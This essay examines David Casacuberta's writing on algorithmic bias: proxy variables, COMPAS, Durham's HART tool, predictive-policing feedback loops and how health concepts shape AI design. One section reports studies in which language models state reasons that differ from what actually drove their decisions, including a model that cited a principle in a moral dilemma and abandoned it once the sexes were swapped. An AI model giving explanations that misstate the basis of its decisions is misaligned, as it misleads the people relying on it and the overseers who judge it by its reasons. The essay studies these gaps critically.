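# David Casacuberta on algorithmic bias and fairness

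## How machine-learning systems repeat and amplify social bias

David Casacuberta is a philosopher of science and a tenured lecturer in the philosophy department of the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, where he took his doctorate in 1997 with a thesis on the nature of emotion. He writes about what happens when banks, courts, hospitals and police forces use computer systems to judge people, and his current research deals with bias in medical uses of artificial intelligence. His author page at CCCB Lab, the web magazine of Barcelona's Centre de Cultura Contemporània, also lists a prize for a work of internet art and the co-direction of a master's course at the design school Elisava. Ariel Guersenzvaig, a design ethicist who has written several papers on AI with him, works at Elisava too.

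Casacuberta uses the term "algorithmic injustice" for unfair decisions that result from using learned systems on people. It is also the title of an essay published by the magazine CCCB Lab no later than March 2017. The magazine published two more of Casacuberta's essays in 2018, *Bias in a feedback loop* and a companion piece about a risk-scoring tool used by police in Durham, England. In January 2018, Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig used the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's account of expertise to ask what a program would need to make ethical judgements, in *Using Dreyfus' legacy to understand justice in algorithm-based processes*. In *Inteligencia artificial y la búsqueda de una sociedad más justa*, written for issue 113 of the magazine *Telos* (about 2020), Casacuberta argued that learned systems can spread injustice but can also help expose it. A 2023 paper with ten co-authors, including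 Guersenzvaig, covers biased AI systems in the COVID-19 pandemic, and a four-page article from April 2025 covers AI applied to breast disease.

The essays and the 2018 paper each explain part of how bias enters a machine-learning system and grows there, but the parts are not all consistent with one another.

### Learning from past decisions

Machine learning means building a program by fitting it to past examples instead of writing its rules by hand. In the first CCCB Lab essay, Casacuberta gives the example of a bank. A programmer compiles a database of past borrowers that records their age, sex, average wage, tax paid, city and neighbourhood, whether they repaid, and how often they were late. A statistical procedure searches these cases, called the training data, for patterns that connect the borrowers' characteristics with the recorded outcome, called the label. The finished program applies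 those patterns to a new applicant and returns a probability of repayment. It works on strings of numbers, with no representation of what a wage or a neighbourhood is. Casacuberta complains that developers usually judge the result by its reliability alone.

Such a procedure will use any column of data that improves its predictions. Casacuberta tells the story of a US Army program of the 1980s that detected camouflaged tanks in photographs with perfect accuracy. Its makers then noticed that the pictures with tanks had been taken in the evening and the others at midday, so the program had learned to tell them apart by the position of the sun. The story circulates in several incompatible versions and nobody has traced it to a documented experiment, so it is better treated as a parable, but shortcuts of this kind do occur in real systems.

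How prejudice enters a machine-learning system depends on the label. Sometimes the label is an earlier decision, such as whether a judge jailed a defendant before trial. If judges detained Black defendants more readily than white ones in similar cases, the program that best fits the records will repeat the difference. Casacuberta describes this case in *Telos*. Developers collect earlier decisions, mark which were correct, and trust the program to do at least as well as the people who made them. In other systems the label is a later event, such as a default on a loan. A loan officer's prejudice can't directly affect that label, but it can still affect who appears in the data, since a bank observes repayment only from people it lent to. The records may also capture such events unevenly. Casacuberta does not distinguish these two kinds of label, which causes some trouble in his main example.

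### Why deleting ethnicity does not work

Casacuberta argues that removing the column that records race is not enough to remove bias, and the argument is sound. Suppose the judges whose decisions make up the training data took ethnic origin into account, consciously or not. Their decisions then correlate with ethnicity. If other columns also correlate with ethnicity, the fitting procedure can use them as proxies, or stand-ins, for the missing category. His example is a person's neighbourhood combined with their first name and surname.

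A hypothetical example shows how a surname and an address alone can indicate ethnicity, even when the data doesn't record it. If a minority makes up 20 per cent of a city, the odds that a random resident belongs to it are 1 to 4. Members of the minority are four times as likely as other residents to live in a certain neighbourhood, so knowing that a person lives there raises the odds to 1 to 1. They are also ten times as likely to have a certain surname. If name and address are otherwise unrelated, knowing both raises the odds to 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91 per cent. The program doesn't need to calculate this probability separately. It only has to give weight to the name and address because they help predict the judges' decisions.

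One real case is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which Durham police used to estimate who was likely to reoffend. Casacuberta's essay on HART for CCCB Lab states that it derived ethnic origin from first names. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police* reports instead that the force bought postcode profiles from the data company Experian and fed them into HART, and that one of the profile categories explicitly named Asian heritage. Fair Trials campaigns for a ban on such systems, but the detail is specific, and it is worse than Casacuberta's version because the purchased data already labelled ethnicity, so HART did not need to infer it from addresses.

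Deleting the proxies as well does little to solve the problem. A neighbourhood also carries information about income, transport and housing, some of which a lender or a probation service may have good reason to use, and once it is removed, other columns still partly act as proxies. The harm comes from combining a proxy with a skewed label. Legal scholars have also begun to distinguish the ways in which discrimination arises. *Five forms of algorithmic discrimination* (2025) lists five, including proxy variables, biased correlations and negative feedback loops.

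### What an arrest record measures

For systems that predict crime, the label is usually an arrest or some other police record, which depends on both how often people offend and how often the police find out. If 30 per cent of people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch half the reoffenders in one group and a quarter in the other, the records will show rates of 15 and 7.5 per cent. A program could reproduce those records perfectly and still wrongly show one group reoffending at twice the rate of the other.

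Predictive policing means forecasting where crime will occur in order to send patrols there. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) borrows a distinction from Danielle Ensign and colleagues between reported incidents, which members of the public bring to the police, and discovered incidents, which officers observe themselves. The number of discovered incidents in a street depends on how many officers are there, and PredPol, a commercial forecasting program, included these incidents in its data. The primer also repeats a comparison with earthquakes. Similar mathematics works well for them because seismographs are everywhere and detect every earthquake, whereas police officers are spread much less evenly.

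Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig also use PredPol as an example, following Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. The model counted minor offences such as vagrancy and directed officers to places where vagrancy was visible. The officers dealt with it and recorded it, and the rising count made the same places look more criminal in the next forecast.

Ziosi and Pruss (2024) studied a crime-prediction algorithm in Chicago whose developers had demonstrated "enforcement bias", meaning disproportionate patrols or arrests in certain neighbourhoods. They interviewed researchers, community organisations and public employees, who diagnosed the bias differently and used their diagnoses to support the reforms they favoured. People could use the same evidence to challenge existing policing or to affirm it.

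### COMPAS

Casacuberta returns most often to the case of COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which the company Northpointe built and courts across the United States adopted. Third Bit's *Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2026) explains that COMPAS scores a defendant's likelihood of reoffending from one to ten. Judges in Broward County, Florida, used these scores in bail and sentencing decisions, it adds, though the decision stays with the judge.

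In May 2016 Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores from Broward County with whether defendants later reoffended. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged about 45 per cent of Black defendants and about 24 per cent of white defendants as likely reoffenders. Researchers call this share the false positive rate. White defendants were more likely than Black defendants to receive a low score and then commit a new offence. Northpointe disputed the analysis, and according to MIT Technology Review the two sides were using different measures of fairness.

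In *Telos*, Casacuberta writes that if the database captures the criteria by which American courts decide on bail, one has to admit that the system of justice is racist. The condition does not hold as he states it, because COMPAS predicts reoffending and does not imitate bail decisions. A skewed score is therefore poor evidence about how judges reason. It may well reflect how the police make arrests, together with whatever social conditions lie behind real differences in offending. That could be a different but equally serious charge against American criminal justice, though arrest data alone cannot separate the two causes.

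The joint paper attributes the disparity to the large number of Black people in American prisons, and explicitly not to racist developers. Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig argue that a program looking for patterns in such examples takes a shortcut and "simplistically focuses on race", and that the pattern would never emerge if the records did not include race as a category. A larger problem with the paper is that race is not an input to COMPAS, according to its makers. The scores come from a questionnaire about the defendant's criminal history and attitudes to crime. So the program cannot literally focus on race, yet the disparity emerged anyway. The *Telos* essay's argument about proxies explains how this can happen, and contradicts the earlier paper on this point. A long arrest record can act as a proxy in COMPAS, as a surname does in the bail example.

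Over-representation alone is not enough to explain a high score. If Black defendants made up most of a training set but reoffended, on record, exactly as often as white defendants who gave the same answers, a fitting procedure would have no basis for rating them as more dangerous. The skew has to lie in the relation between the inputs and the recorded outcome, which is why it matters so much what an arrest measures.

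### Knives, scalpels and guillotines

In a March 2017 comment on the first CCCB Lab essay, Ramon Crehuet objected that a single mother in a poor neighbourhood had trouble getting credit long before machine learning. Casacuberta agreed that opaque programs were neither the only source of injustice nor the main one. He replied that he had wanted to point out an additional source that people tend to overlook.

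*Bias in a feedback loop* responds to a stronger form of the objection. Casacuberta ascribes it to technological solutionists, people who think that most social and political problems come from human inefficiency and that digital technology can solve them. In their view, an algorithm is like a knife, in that only the person using it can be just or unjust. At worst, they think, an algorithm preserves an injustice that people created, and other algorithms can detect and remove it.

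His first reply is that knives in the abstract do not exist. People design each kind for a purpose, and most purposes have an ethical side. A scalpel can kill, but its makers meant it for surgery. A guillotine looks neutral only if one imagines a far-fetched use for it, such as halving watermelons. Volkswagen's programmers wrote an algorithm to deceive, making diesel cars appear cleaner than they were.

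This refutes the slogan, but it supports Casacuberta's own case less than he suggests. The guillotine and the Volkswagen software are objectionable because of what their designers wanted. The designers of a credit model want to know who will repay, which is a respectable purpose, and by his account the unfairness is unintended, so an argument from purpose doesn't apply to it. A critic could argue more narrowly that the choice of label is itself a design decision with ethical content. Crehuet made a similar point when he observed that people choose the criteria at a different time from when the program applies them, which blurs responsibility.

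Casacuberta's second reply is that putting a learned system into a biased setting has consequences of its own. People act on its biased decisions, which make the world slightly more unequal, and the statistics of that more unequal world become the input for the next decisions. The result is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions change the data from which it later learns. He compares it to an electric guitar left beside its amplifier, which grows louder until it hurts the ears. If he is right, the claim that algorithms at worst preserve existing injustice is false.

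### When a loop amplifies

Casacuberta uses one name for several kinds of feedback loop. In *Telos*, he imagines courts that train new systems on the verdicts of old ones, in the style of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. He expects the bias at least to persist and very probably to grow. The comparison makes the courts' method look more reliable than it is, because a bail system learning from its own verdicts lacks the outside check that the rules of Go provide by settling who won each game. In the PredPol example, the loop operates through police records. In the Durham essay, it operates through behaviour. Casacuberta writes that if every David in a certain neighbourhood had a criminal record, the police would be at his door every five minutes, and he might end up committing a crime out of sheer exasperation.

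Whether any such loop amplifies bias depends on how decisions respond to data. In an invented example, two districts, A and B, have the same amount of crime, but for some historical reason A gets 60 per cent of the patrols and B gets 40. Patrols detect crime in proportion to their numbers, so A also accounts for 60 per cent of detections. The police then reallocate patrols based on these detections, and the process repeats.

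If patrols are proportional to detections, the split stays at 60/40 in every later round. If they are proportional to the square of detections, A's share rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69 per cent, in the next round and to between 83 and 84 per cent in the round after that. If they are proportional to the square root, the split gradually returns towards equality. The table gives A's share of the patrols in per cent.

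| How patrols follow detected crime | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 60.0 | 55.1 | 52.5 | 51.3 |
| In proportion | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| In proportion, with 10% more crime in A | 60.0 | 62.3 | 64.5 | 66.6 |
| Square | 60.0 | 69.2 | 83.5 | 96.2 |

In general, suppose areas A and B have equal crime, the ratio of patrols in A to patrols in B is *r*, and police assign patrols in proportion to detections raised to the power *k*. The next ratio is then *r* to the power *k*, so the gap grows when *k* is greater than 1, stays the same when it equals 1 and shrinks when it is less than 1. A similar condition applies to Casacuberta's guitar example. An amplifier howls only when the sound returns to the pickup stronger than it left, and the same loop is harmless at a lower volume.

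The third row of the table supports Casacuberta. The proportional rule is stable only if crime is exactly equal. If A has 10 per cent more crime, a split of about 52/48 would be justified, but each round multiplies the ratio by 1.1, and after twenty rounds A has 91 per cent of the patrols. This happens because each round counts A's extra crime again, on top of the extra patrols produced by the previous count.

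Real decision rules also often turn small differences in score into large differences in treatment. If a police department sends its spare cars only to the highest-ranked district, a 60/40 split between two districts becomes 100/0. Loan and detention decisions work in much the same way because they reduce a probability to a yes or a no. Casacuberta therefore has reason to expect that bias will probably grow in many systems, but his statement in *Bias in a feedback loop* that the system will gradually become more unequal is too strong as a general law.

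The solutionists are partly right here too, because more calculation, the remedy Casacuberta distrusts, can correct the skew. If the police log where their patrols went, they can divide detections by patrols. Sixty detections from 60 patrols and 40 from 40 give the same rate, so the next allocation is 50/50. Reports from the public also help, provided people in both districts are equally willing to call the police. If half of all records came from such reports, the proportional rule would move the split from 60/40 to 55/45 and then to 52.5/47.5. These corrections depend on someone having recorded the patrols and thought to ask about them.

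Published research has also moved from a general warning to a conditional one. The theoretical study by Ensign and colleagues modelled the assignment of an officer between two neighbourhoods and found runaway amplification. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* still makes the general claim in October 2026, stating that an algorithm such as PredPol both hardens and enhances the bias in policing. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) tested the claim more realistically by running three systems on real crime data from Baltimore. Amplification, defined as a falling trend in equality of treatment, appeared in most scenarios but was not constant. It could subside and later intensify again when the distribution of newly reported and discovered crime changed enough to draw the police to other neighbourhoods.

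The Baltimore study simulated only a limited period because, over longer runs, the underlying pattern of crime shifts and becomes hard to separate from the effect of the feedback loop. Its result supports Casacuberta's claim that such loops tend to amplify bias, but contradicts his claim that the bias grows steadily. Changes in the incoming crime data interrupted the growth, and a system for pre-trial detention has much less new data of this kind to draw on. A court that jails a defendant until trial never finds out whether that person would have stayed out of trouble, so the records don't show when a risk score was too high, and the next version of the system can't learn from the error.

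## Why an accurate prediction can still be an unjust decision

Casacuberta holds that using a program to judge people could be unjust even if the police had repaired their records and the program never misjudged anyone. His 2018 essay on HART for CCCB Lab opens with an imaginary judge who finds a defendant guilty from first name, age, neighbourhood and school marks. He writes that such a verdict would cause a scandal, yet the Durham police were doing something similar, and that this would conflict with our idea of justice even if the program were always right.

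HART classified people under arrest as high risk if it predicted they would commit a serious offence in the next two years, moderate risk if it predicted a lesser one, and low risk if it predicted none. According to *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018), HART's builders fitted 509 decision trees, each a chain of if-then questions, to about 104,000 custody records from 2008 to 2012. Each tree assigned the person to a category, and HART used the most common result. Of the 34 facts HART used about a person, 30 concerned offences, custody or police intelligence. The other four were age, sex and two codes based on the postcode.

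A first name and a school record do not appear on that list, so Casacuberta's description seems wrong. But one of the codes was Mosaic, a profile that the force bought from Experian. *Police use Experian Marketing Data for AI Custody Decisions* (2018), an exposé by the privacy campaign Big Brother Watch, lists names linked to ethnicity and school exam results among the data behind Mosaic, so both had reached HART indirectly. Durham dropped the Mosaic data less than three weeks after the exposé, as Big Brother Watch (2019) learned through a freedom of information request.

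### Causes and reasons

Casacuberta's argument rests on a distinction between causes and reasons that he takes from the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. Causes bring about an event, while reasons make an action intelligible or justified. When a driver stops at a red light, nerve signals cause the foot to move, but the driver's reason is that the law forbids driving on. Von Wright uses the traffic light as an example in *Of Human Freedom* (1984) and adds that the light gives the driver a reason only because the driver understands what it means.

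Casacuberta includes a remark that he attributes to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. A judge who based verdicts on the causes of crimes would have to let everyone go, because every crime has some cause, whether an abusive childhood, an illness or the wiring of the brain.

1. To find someone guilty is to hold that person answerable for an act, which depends on what the person did and for what reasons.
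2. Causes cannot settle this, since every act has them.
3. HART does not even deal in causes. It deals in correlations between police records and later offences.
4. Better accuracy tightens the correlations without turning any of them into a reason.

So a verdict based on HART would be unjust no matter how accurate its predictions were. Casacuberta thinks the same would be true of a verdict based on a future program capable of correct causal reasoning, because the program would still lack access to reasons.

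Casacuberta weakens his argument by confusing the defendant's reasons with the judge's. Wittgenstein's remark concerns the defendant's reasons for the act, while the imaginary judge's speech concerns the judge's reasons for the verdict. The case against HART rests on the speech and needs no theory of action, because a postcode is not a ground for convicting anybody, however well the court understands the defendant's motives.

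Philosophers also dispute the distinction between reasons and causes. Queloz writes in *Two Orders of Things* (2017) that most now follow Donald Davidson, who argued in 1963 that reasons are a kind of cause. Von Wright conceded that the line between the two is "not a clear one".

Neither point weakens the argument much. On Davidson's view, a belief and a desire together cause the action they justify, but the argument depends only on the fact that many other causes justify nothing.

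### Guilt and risk

Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018) explain in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* that HART advised custody officers on who could join Checkpoint, a programme that offered moderate-risk suspects a way to avoid prosecution. A verdict depends on what someone did, whereas decisions about bail, parole or diversion from prosecution also depend on what they might do. A magistrate who refuses bail because the defendant absconded the last three times is making a prediction, and people generally accept this. Casacuberta's first premise is about guilt, which HART never decided, so his conclusion does not apply to HART as it stands.

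A narrower objection does carry over. Unlike living in a certain postcode, absconding is something the defendant did, could have refrained from and can dispute in court. If forward-looking decisions also need grounds that a person can answer, most of HART's inputs meet that requirement better than the imaginary judge's do. However, one input counted intelligence reports about the suspect, which record police suspicions rather than court findings.

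Predictions can also lead to unequal treatment. Of two people arrested for the same act, one could go to court and the other to rehabilitation because a program predicted different behaviour for each. Fair Trials found that Durham police assessed 12,200 people 22,265 times and produced 3,292 high-risk ratings. A high-risk rating made a person ineligible for the Checkpoint rehabilitation programme. Fair Trials argues that punishing people for predicted behaviour is incompatible with the presumption of innocence. That goes too far, since a suspect who is denied Checkpoint can still contest the charge, but the forecasts did influence who was charged.

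The perfect predictor is a thought experiment, and Durham's tool, HART, was far less accurate. In a test on almost 15,000 custody events from 2013, it was right 62.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 48 per cent for always guessing "moderate". The error figures that Scantamburlo and colleagues reproduce imply that only about a third of the high-risk forecasts were followed by a serious offence within two years, so the most likely complaint from a suspect rated high risk was that the forecast was wrong. The overprediction was partly deliberate, because the builders preferred overestimating risk to missing a dangerous offender and accepted about two errors of the cautious kind for each dangerous one.

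### Ethical skill as trained intuition

Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig use Hubert Dreyfus's work to ask what a program would need beyond correlations. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described five stages in learning a skill:

- A novice follows taught rules whatever the circumstances.
- An advanced beginner starts to adapt the rules to features of the situation.
- A competent performer has too many rules to handle and so plans, picking out what matters for a longer-term goal.
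- A proficient performer sees at once what matters but still works out what to do.
- An expert usually sees what to do as well, and does it without deliberating.

The brothers thought ethics develops in the same way. A beginner follows the maxim never to lie, while an expert lies or tells the truth depending on the situation. Experts still deliberate over novel problems, but they do so by examining their intuitions while staying involved in the situation, rather than falling back on detached principles.

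Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig amend this account by arguing that ethical skill has an unspoken layer from the start. A chess player begins with explicit rules, but children come across treachery and theft in fairy tales and cartoons before anyone defines the words for them. A program made only of written rules would lack this layer, and might give more weight to the cost of repairing a Tesla than to the insurance payment for hitting a child.

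Pattern-matching has a different defect. A system trained on a court's past decisions has no way of telling which of them were unfair. The two philosophers conclude that what should be the case can never be deduced from past examples. This is too strong if the examples include people's moral judgements, and their own design for an artificial expert relies on such examples. It would need four abilities:

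- explicit ethical concepts with which to justify its decisions;
- enough autonomy to make sense of its surroundings, perhaps through artificial emotions;
- a learned component that captures people's unreflective ethical judgements;
- a way to frame a situation and reframe it from several perspectives.

Casacuberta illustrates what the systems of the time lacked with a photograph that Facebook removed from a Norwegian journalist's account in 2016. It shows Kim Phúc, a nine-year-old girl, running naked from a napalm attack in Vietnam. By Casacuberta's account, an algorithm had classified it as possible pornography. Facebook restored it after protests from a newspaper, the Norwegian government and thousands of users. Casacuberta argues that seeing why the picture is not pornographic requires knowing what a war is and how a child feels when fire falls from the sky. Measuring exposed skin, or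 similarity to images on a pornographic website, does not provide that knowledge.

Casacuberta's example supports his point less clearly than he suggests. Facebook at first defended the removal by saying that it is hard to decide when an image of a naked child is acceptable. The people who wrote that defence presumably understood what war is, but they were applying a rule, as Dreyfus's novice would, and their understanding did not prevent the mistake.

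Dreyfus believed that machines could never acquire such understanding. Casacuberta calls himself agnostic. He sees no reason in principle why an artificial intelligence could not one day rival human abilities, though in 2018 he suspected this was far off. The joint paper also leaves the question open, and proposes committees of experts and ordinary citizens in the meantime.

### What corrects an intuition

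The essay also quotes US Supreme Court justice Potter Stewart, who wrote in 1964 that he could not define hard-core pornography but knew it when he saw it. Casacuberta admires this as a statement of intuitive knowledge. His admiration is hard to reconcile with the essay's opening, where he faults HART for lacking reasons. A defendant whose judge claimed to know guilt on sight would have as much reason to complain as one convicted because of a postcode. The joint paper partly resolves this problem by calling for explicit concepts, so that an expert must justify a decision as well as reach it.

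A harder problem is that trained intuition can be prejudiced. In Casacuberta's account of how a program becomes biased, the biased examples it learns from are decisions by experienced judges. Losing corrects a chess player's bad habits, but for ethics Dreyfus relies on people's satisfaction or regret about what they did, provided other experts share it. Experts who share a prejudice will endorse one another's mistakes.

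Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig suggest that suspicion of COMPAS began with a feeling that something was not right. It may have, but there was no evidence for it until journalists counted the errors for Black and white defendants. Such counts are a way to check intuitions from outside the circle of experts, as are appeals and complaints from the people affected.

In a rare comparison of experienced judgement with a program, custody officers in Durham made their own forecasts alongside HART's. Oswald and colleagues report that the two agreed only 55.5 per cent of the time. Officers avoided the extremes and rated 61.4 per cent of suspects as moderate risk. Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reports that in a two-year follow-up HART was right in 53.8 per cent of cases and the officers in 52.2 per cent. On this task, years of experience gave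 the officers no advantage over a program with no understanding, though forecasting is not the same as ethical judgement.

### Language models that give reasons

When Casacuberta wrote about HART, no program could discuss a defendant's circumstances. Language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and answer in ordinary prose, now do this routinely. They can cite ethical concepts and describe a case from several points of view, which looks like two of the four abilities. But the reasons they state may have nothing to do with the answers they give.

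In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. They made pairs of applications that differed in one respect, such as a name or a sentence about religion, and compared the decisions. They classed a factor as unspoken if it had a statistically significant effect but the model cited it in at most 30 per cent of the cases where the decision flipped. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the flipped cases. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as decisive against one applicant and as outweighed by good credit for the other.

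This resembles the case of the imaginary judge, except that the judge now leaves out the objectionable part of the speech. The unstated effects of gender and race in hiring were small, between 2.7 and 5.1 points, and favoured women and applicants with names associated with Black Americans, the opposite of what one would expect if the models had simply inherited the usual prejudices. About a third of the effects across the study have confidence intervals that include zero, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

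Other experiments found similar gaps. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 slightly favored women when choosing between immigration applicants, even though it stated that gender should not influence such decisions. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), the stated age of a text's author affected how models graded the text, but the models almost never mentioned age. Gender labels had no systematic effect.

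A model's stated reasons can still help people predict its decisions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from medicine, business and ethics. Other models predicted each model's answer to the second case, first without its explanation of the first case and then with it. The explanations reduced the number of wrong predictions by 11 to 37 per cent, and a model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones. But between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations misled every predictor.

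One of the misleading explanations concerned a moral dilemma. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) documents gender bias in moral judgements across a wider range of models.

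The swerving car shows what is missing more clearly than the contrast between causes and reasons. On Queloz's reading of Wittgenstein, when a person sincerely gives a reason, we treat what she says as her reason and hold her to it, rather than as a description of an inner mechanism. GPT-5.2 stated a principle and was not bound by it in the next case. People also break their principles and may invent their reasons afterwards, but researchers can present the same defendant to a model thousands of times under different surnames, which nobody can do with a judge.

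Stronger models have since replaced the ones in these experiments, but they don't necessarily give better explanations. Mayne and colleagues found no clear improvement with size among the commercial models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also criticizes the tests, arguing that existing methods are unsuited to explanations of this kind, partly because asking a model to explain itself may change its decision.

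It is harder to establish how well the models judge moral questions. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance (giving acceptable answers) from moral competence (giving them for appropriate reasons). *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises their worry as a "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Some researchers therefore score whether a model identifies and weighs the relevant features of a case, using ethicists' answers as the standard.

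Even a high score would not fully answer Casacuberta's question. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that accounts of human moral judgement usually include emotion, bodily experience and social learning, and that current models lack moral competence if the term requires responsibility and concern for others. Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig asked for something similar when they proposed artificial emotions. A court might reasonably accept less, such as a system whose stated grounds are relevant, can be challenged and do not change with the defendant's name.

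## Writing down the concepts behind a design, with health as the test case

The explanation a program produces for a decision can be a poor guide to how it was reached, but the people who built the program can give reasons too. Casacuberta, Guersenzvaig and Moyano-Fernández (2022), in *Justificatory explanations in machine learning*, ask development teams to write a justificatory explanation, a short document in which a team states how it understands its key concepts, how these shaped the design, and why. They focus on the ideas people bring to a project, often without noticing, and leave aside the code, the statistics and the make-up of the training data.

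Their main example is a phone app that records a person's snoring, along with details such as heart rate, weight and habits, to warn of health risks. Heavy snoring is associated with high blood pressure, heart conditions and stroke. "Healthy" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Telling a user that ten pauses in breathing per hour are a risk factor also means advising the user to do something about them. Somebody had to decide that snoring was worth tracking and how much was excessive.

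### What a team has to write

A justificatory explanation has three parts:

- an account of how the team understands the concepts central to the project;
- an account of how that understanding guided its decisions, from defining the problem to releasing the system;
- reasons that the team believes could justify those decisions.

A paragraph might be enough for the snoring app. The team could write that it defines health as bodily functioning typical of a person's age and sex, and therefore compared each user's breathing with that of similar people. It could add that it ignored housing and work because doctors can measure and treat breathing problems directly.

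Casacuberta and colleagues ask only that a reader can see how the team understood its terms and how this led to its decisions. They think it would be too much to require that a well-informed and impartial observer accept the team's reasons as good ones, though that would be ideal. The reader may still conclude that the concept is wrong and the system harmful. A clear document gives critics something to assess, but it does not make a system fair, and Casacuberta and colleagues don't claim that it does.

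The most persuasive example is a video surveillance system meant to "ensure safety and security" by predicting criminal intentions from people's location, gait and faces. The team would have to write down what connects a person's walk to an intention to commit a crime, and a reviewer could then ask for the evidence. Someone who only compared error rates between groups might miss this problem, because they would already be assuming that there is something to predict. But the reviewer also needs the power to stop the project, and the proposal leaves open who would have it.

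Developers already have formats for documenting their work. A model card, proposed by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues in 2019, covers a model's intended use, training data and test results. A datasheet, proposed by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, covers why somebody created a dataset, what it contains and how they collected it. Model cards include a question about whether the model will inform decisions on matters such as health or safety. Casacuberta and colleagues would add an explanation of what the team means by health, since "saying that the purpose was to improve health will not cut it". The team could put this explanation in either document or in the model's metadata, where developers on the sharing site Hugging Face already declare the carbon emissions from training. It would be particularly useful to a team building on another company's model, whose makers may have understood health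 differently.

An obvious objection is that programmers rarely study the philosophy of medicine. The reply is that they only have to put into words the concepts that already guide them. But a programmer may have only a vague idea of health, and would then have to work out a position for the first time to write it down. Casacuberta and colleagues partly concede this, since they want teams working on high-impact systems to know the alternative concepts, perhaps with help from philosophers, anthropologists and sociologists. That would take much more work than writing a paragraph of documentation.

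### Two definitions of health

The philosopher Christopher Boorse has tried to define health without value judgements. In his biostatistical theory, a part of the body functions normally if it contributes to survival and reproduction at least about as well as is typical in its reference class, meaning an age group of one sex of a species. A disease is an internal state that lowers some function below that level, and health is the absence of disease. An exceptionally efficient heart is unusual but not diseased, because its function is not below that level. Tooth decay is awkward for the theory because it is both typical and a disease. Boorse answers that it comes from the environment and is not part of the species' design.

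The choice of reference class can determine whether a person counts as healthy. In an example with invented figures, a 50-year-old man with obesity stops breathing ten times an hour in his sleep. He counts as unhealthy if the app compares him with all men his age, whose typical figure is four, but as healthy if it compares him only with men his age who have obesity, whose typical figure is twelve.

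Boorse can reply that men with obesity are not a proper reference class, because the members of a class must share a natural design. Casacuberta and colleagues, building on the philosopher Elselijn Kingma, answer that no empirical fact makes young adults a proper class and people with obesity an improper one. We reject the second class because we already think of obesity as something to avoid, which is a value judgement. They add that Boorse's classes may also depend on race in some cases, which could hide an injustice. If members of a group breathe badly because they live on polluted streets, comparing them only with one another makes the damage look normal.

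Guersenzvaig and Casacuberta (2022), in *La quimera de la objetividad algorítmica*, argue that a defender of Boorse cannot rely on a learning program to find the right classes in the data without anybody choosing them. Guersenzvaig (2024) develops the argument in *Can machine learning make naturalism about health truly naturalistic?*. If a program learns from labelled examples, somebody must already have labelled people as healthy or sick, which makes the definition circular. A program that groups unlabelled records avoids those labels, but a theory is still needed to identify which group is healthy.

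In their 2022 essay, Guersenzvaig and Casacuberta also answer the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who wrote that learning algorithms are no more racist than the formula *y = ax + b*. To show that arithmetic stops being neutral once somebody decides what the numbers mean, they imagine a payroll program that subtracts 10 per cent from the salary of anyone with a 1 in the column for sex, where 1 stands for "woman".

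Other definitions accept value judgements from the start. The World Health Organization's definition, "complete physical, mental and social well-being", sets the standard so high that hardly anybody counts as healthy, and it doesn't help a developer choose what to measure. Lennart Nordenfelt defines health as the ability to achieve one's vital goals. Thomas Schramme has objected that an ambitious athlete who never succeeds professionally may be miserable without being ill.

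The capabilities approach tries to avoid this by setting a minimum. It defines health as a person's real ability to do the basic things that a life with human dignity requires. Martha Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes life, bodily integrity, affiliation with other people and play, though other supporters of the approach dispute her list. The athlete can fall short of a cherished goal and still be above the minimum.

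### The snoring app in four stages

A team that follows Boorse's theory defines its problem by asking whose breathing is abnormal. A team that thinks in terms of capabilities would ask what prevents people from living well, and might decide that snoring is the wrong thing to track. Poor housing, bad food and a lack of places to exercise can also contribute to heart disease. The first team's app would miss people who are at risk because of these social determinants of health but don't snore. The second team's approach would give users less privacy, because the team would need to know about their moods, habits and life plans. Casacuberta and colleagues concede that Boorse's approach is better at protecting sensitive data.

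A developer could object that the app only predicts strokes, which are bad on any definition of health. This is partly right, because two teams with different philosophies could build the same stroke predictor. The concept of health matters more when a team chooses what to predict. The app could also look for daytime sleepiness, car accidents caused by tiredness or quarrels between couples, and a team can't decide from medical statistics alone which of these deserves attention.

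The first team can get most of its data from medical records. The second has to combine several sources, which makes it easier to identify people in supposedly anonymous databases. It also needs proxies for social and economic status, such as type of insurance, property value or social media activity, and each of these excludes some people. Social media data leave out people without internet access, and property values don't identify people who are materially secure but in poor mental health. Owning a bicycle means little where there are no cycle paths. A broader concept of health can therefore also produce a biased dataset.

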